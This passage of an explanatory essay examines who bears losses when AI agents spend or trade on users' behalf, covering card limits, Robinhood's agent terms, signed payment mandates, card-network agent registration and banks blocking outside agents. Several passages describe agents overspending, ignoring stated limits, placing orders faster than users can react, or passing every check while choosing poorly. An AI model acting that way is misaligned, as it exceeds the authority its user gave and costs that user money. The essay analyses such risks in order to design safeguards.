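A monthly limit of $200 set on the card would block the purchase of the $900 chair. If the limit were only written in the user's instructions, the agent could misread or ignore it. But the card limit resets each month, so an agent that wasted the full amount every month would cost its user $2,400 in a year.

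Robinhood's terms put the remaining losses on the customer, who assumes "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". The company also says it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit outside agents. It promises that if a trade or payment looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. That could help settle a dispute, but the terms exclude responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions.

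The "all risk" wording appears in the disclosures about trading, where customers already have fewer legal protections. Regulation E generally does not cover transfers made to buy or sell securities. Cardholders still have dispute rights for purchases on the agent's credit card.

A customer who replaces a robo-adviser with an agent may also lose the ability to claim against an adviser. Betterment had to pay for its coding errors because it was managing clients' money and owed them a duty. At Robinhood, "all investment decisions are yours", including those an agent makes. If the agent fails to harvest a tax loss, the customer may have nobody to claim against.

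A shut-off button can't undo what an agent has already done. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees testing an unreleased Robinhood agent, switching the agent off stops new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. The agent could run scheduled tasks as often as once a minute, so it could place many orders before its user read the first notification.

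Robinhood now asks customers to approve each trade by default, according to its *Put institutional power to work*. This should catch more errors than notifying them afterwards, if they read what they approve. About 200,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them, according to company figures reported by Finder. That averages about $8,000 in trades per account, but it doesn't show how much anyone deposited or lost.

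Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant praised Robinhood's controls at a conference in June but said regulators still had to agree on who is responsible when an agent fails. Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the bank Truist, expected new regulation to come only through "a new set of accidents", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

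### Signed approvals and card-network schemes

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* describes two signed records that Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates. An "Intent Mandate" records what the user told the agent, such as a price limit, a preferred shop or a requirement that the purchase be refundable. A "Cart Mandate" then confirms the specific purchase. Either the user approves it, or the agent does so within the limits of the Intent Mandate.

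In the chair example, the first record would contain $200 and the second $900. If the payment system compares them before the purchase, it can refuse the transaction. If nobody compares them until the customer complains, the records still prove that the agent overspent, but that proof would be more useful against the agent's maker than against the bank. It may not help against the bank because the commentary to Regulation E makes the customer liable even when everyone agrees that whoever was given authority exceeded it.

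The signed records also can't settle disputes about conditions the user didn't state. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a trip meeting every stated condition but leaving only one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. The records would match, but the passenger could still miss the second flight.

Visa now requires companies that let users pay through agents to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce controls that match those instructions, and keep records. Mastercard issues tokens that tie one agent to one customer's account. These schemes let a shop tell an approved agent from an unknown program, and a bank may be able to cut off one agent without cancelling the customer's card. A company that follows a network's rules avoids the network's fines, but a customer whose agent overspent can still sue it.

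Card networks also promise customers "zero liability" for unauthorized payments, which is more generous than the $50 limit set by law. But the promise covers only unauthorized use, so it may not help a customer whose own agent bought the wrong chair. Payment methods outside the card networks may lack even that promise. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for low fees could send payments through newer systems, such as those based on stablecoins, without users noticing that they had lost protection.

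### Why banks block outside agents

Large US banks are removing the outside AI agents they detect in customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, names JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley.

Banks have legitimate reasons for this. They built their fraud checks around human behaviour, so the checks may mistake an agent on a distant server for a thief, or one on the customer's own phone for the customer. Ward said he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his bank's systems would distinguish them from him. Customers are also likely to call the bank first when an agent's payment goes wrong.

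Blocking also suits the banks commercially, because an agent that can move money could transfer a customer's savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. According to the bankers' own paper, a financial company could configure its agent to favour its own products, and customers who can use only their bank's agent would be more exposed to such bias. Beliūnas writes that some of the blocking banks are helping to design an official way in for Meta, which suggests they object more to shared passwords than to agents in general.

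When a bank blocks a customer's agent, the customer can no longer have it pay bills in the order that avoids the most fees or look for forgotten subscriptions. A sudden block can also cause harm, for example if it stops the agent on the day a credit card payment is due and the customer assumes the agent has paid.

Many of these services would still work with read-only access, because an agent can find a forgotten subscription without being able to move money. The CFPB was still revising its rules on sharing bank data in January 2026. Ward compared what consumers need with corporate treasury systems, which already give software limited and logged authority to move money. If banks offered that to ordinary customers, fewer people would have a reason to share a password.

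### The limits applied to the earlier cases

The table assumes that the limit worked as intended and that customers used it:

| Limit | Would have prevented | Would have reduced | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate funded account | None | ACI, app stores, LI.FI, 3Commas | Betterment, Schwab, Synapse |
| Spending cap outside the agent's control | Some LI.FI losses | ACI, app stores | Digit, payday lenders, Schwab |
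| Shut-off button | None | App stores, payday lenders, 3Commas | ACI, Betterment |
| Signed approval, checked before each payment | ACI | App stores | Digit, Betterment, payday lenders |
| Registration of agents with a card network | None | None clearly | ACI, Digit |
| Card dispute rights | None | App stores | Apple Card |
| Read-only access | Operator's egg purchase, 3Commas | None | Digit, Schwab |

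Signed approvals would have helped most at ACI. No borrower had approved the test payments, so a bank that required a matching approval for every debit would have rejected them all. A spending cap equal to one monthly payment would have let one wrongful debit through, but it would have reduced the average borrower's total debits from $5,000 to about $1,667. Registration would not have helped, because ACI was a known company authorized to use the network.

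Requiring a signed approval would not have reliably stopped children's purchases at the app stores, because a child can press a button that signs a purchase as easily as one that says "Buy". A monthly cap is more reliable here because it applies no matter who is holding the phone. A $50 cap would have limited the $2,600 Tap Pet Hotel bill to $50 a month.

Caps on transfer size would have done almost nothing for Digit's customers, since a $20 transfer would pass any reasonable limit and can still cause a $35 fee. They needed the bank to enforce a minimum balance, using the current balance instead of one that might be days old. Caps would have done little for payday borrowers either, because the lender was asking for an amount they had agreed to pay. The rule that stops lenders after two failed withdrawals directly limits the fees from repeated attempts.

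Read-only access would have stopped the 3Commas thieves from trading, but it would also have made the trading bots useless. Operator's egg purchase is a better argument for read-only access, because the agent could still have compared prices.

Most of these limits concern payments, so they would not have exposed Betterment's missed tax savings or Schwab's excess cash. An AI agent that always accepts the first offer could stay under its cap, use only approved shops and produce a valid signed record for every purchase. The user or an independent program would have to compare some of its choices with the alternatives to catch this pattern.

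Someone who wants an agent to keep the household stocked could give it a separate card with a $200 monthly limit, a list of approved shops, and a requirement to ask before spending more than $50 at once. The agent could still waste up to $200 a month on purchases too small to need approval, and the user would have to read the card statement to notice.
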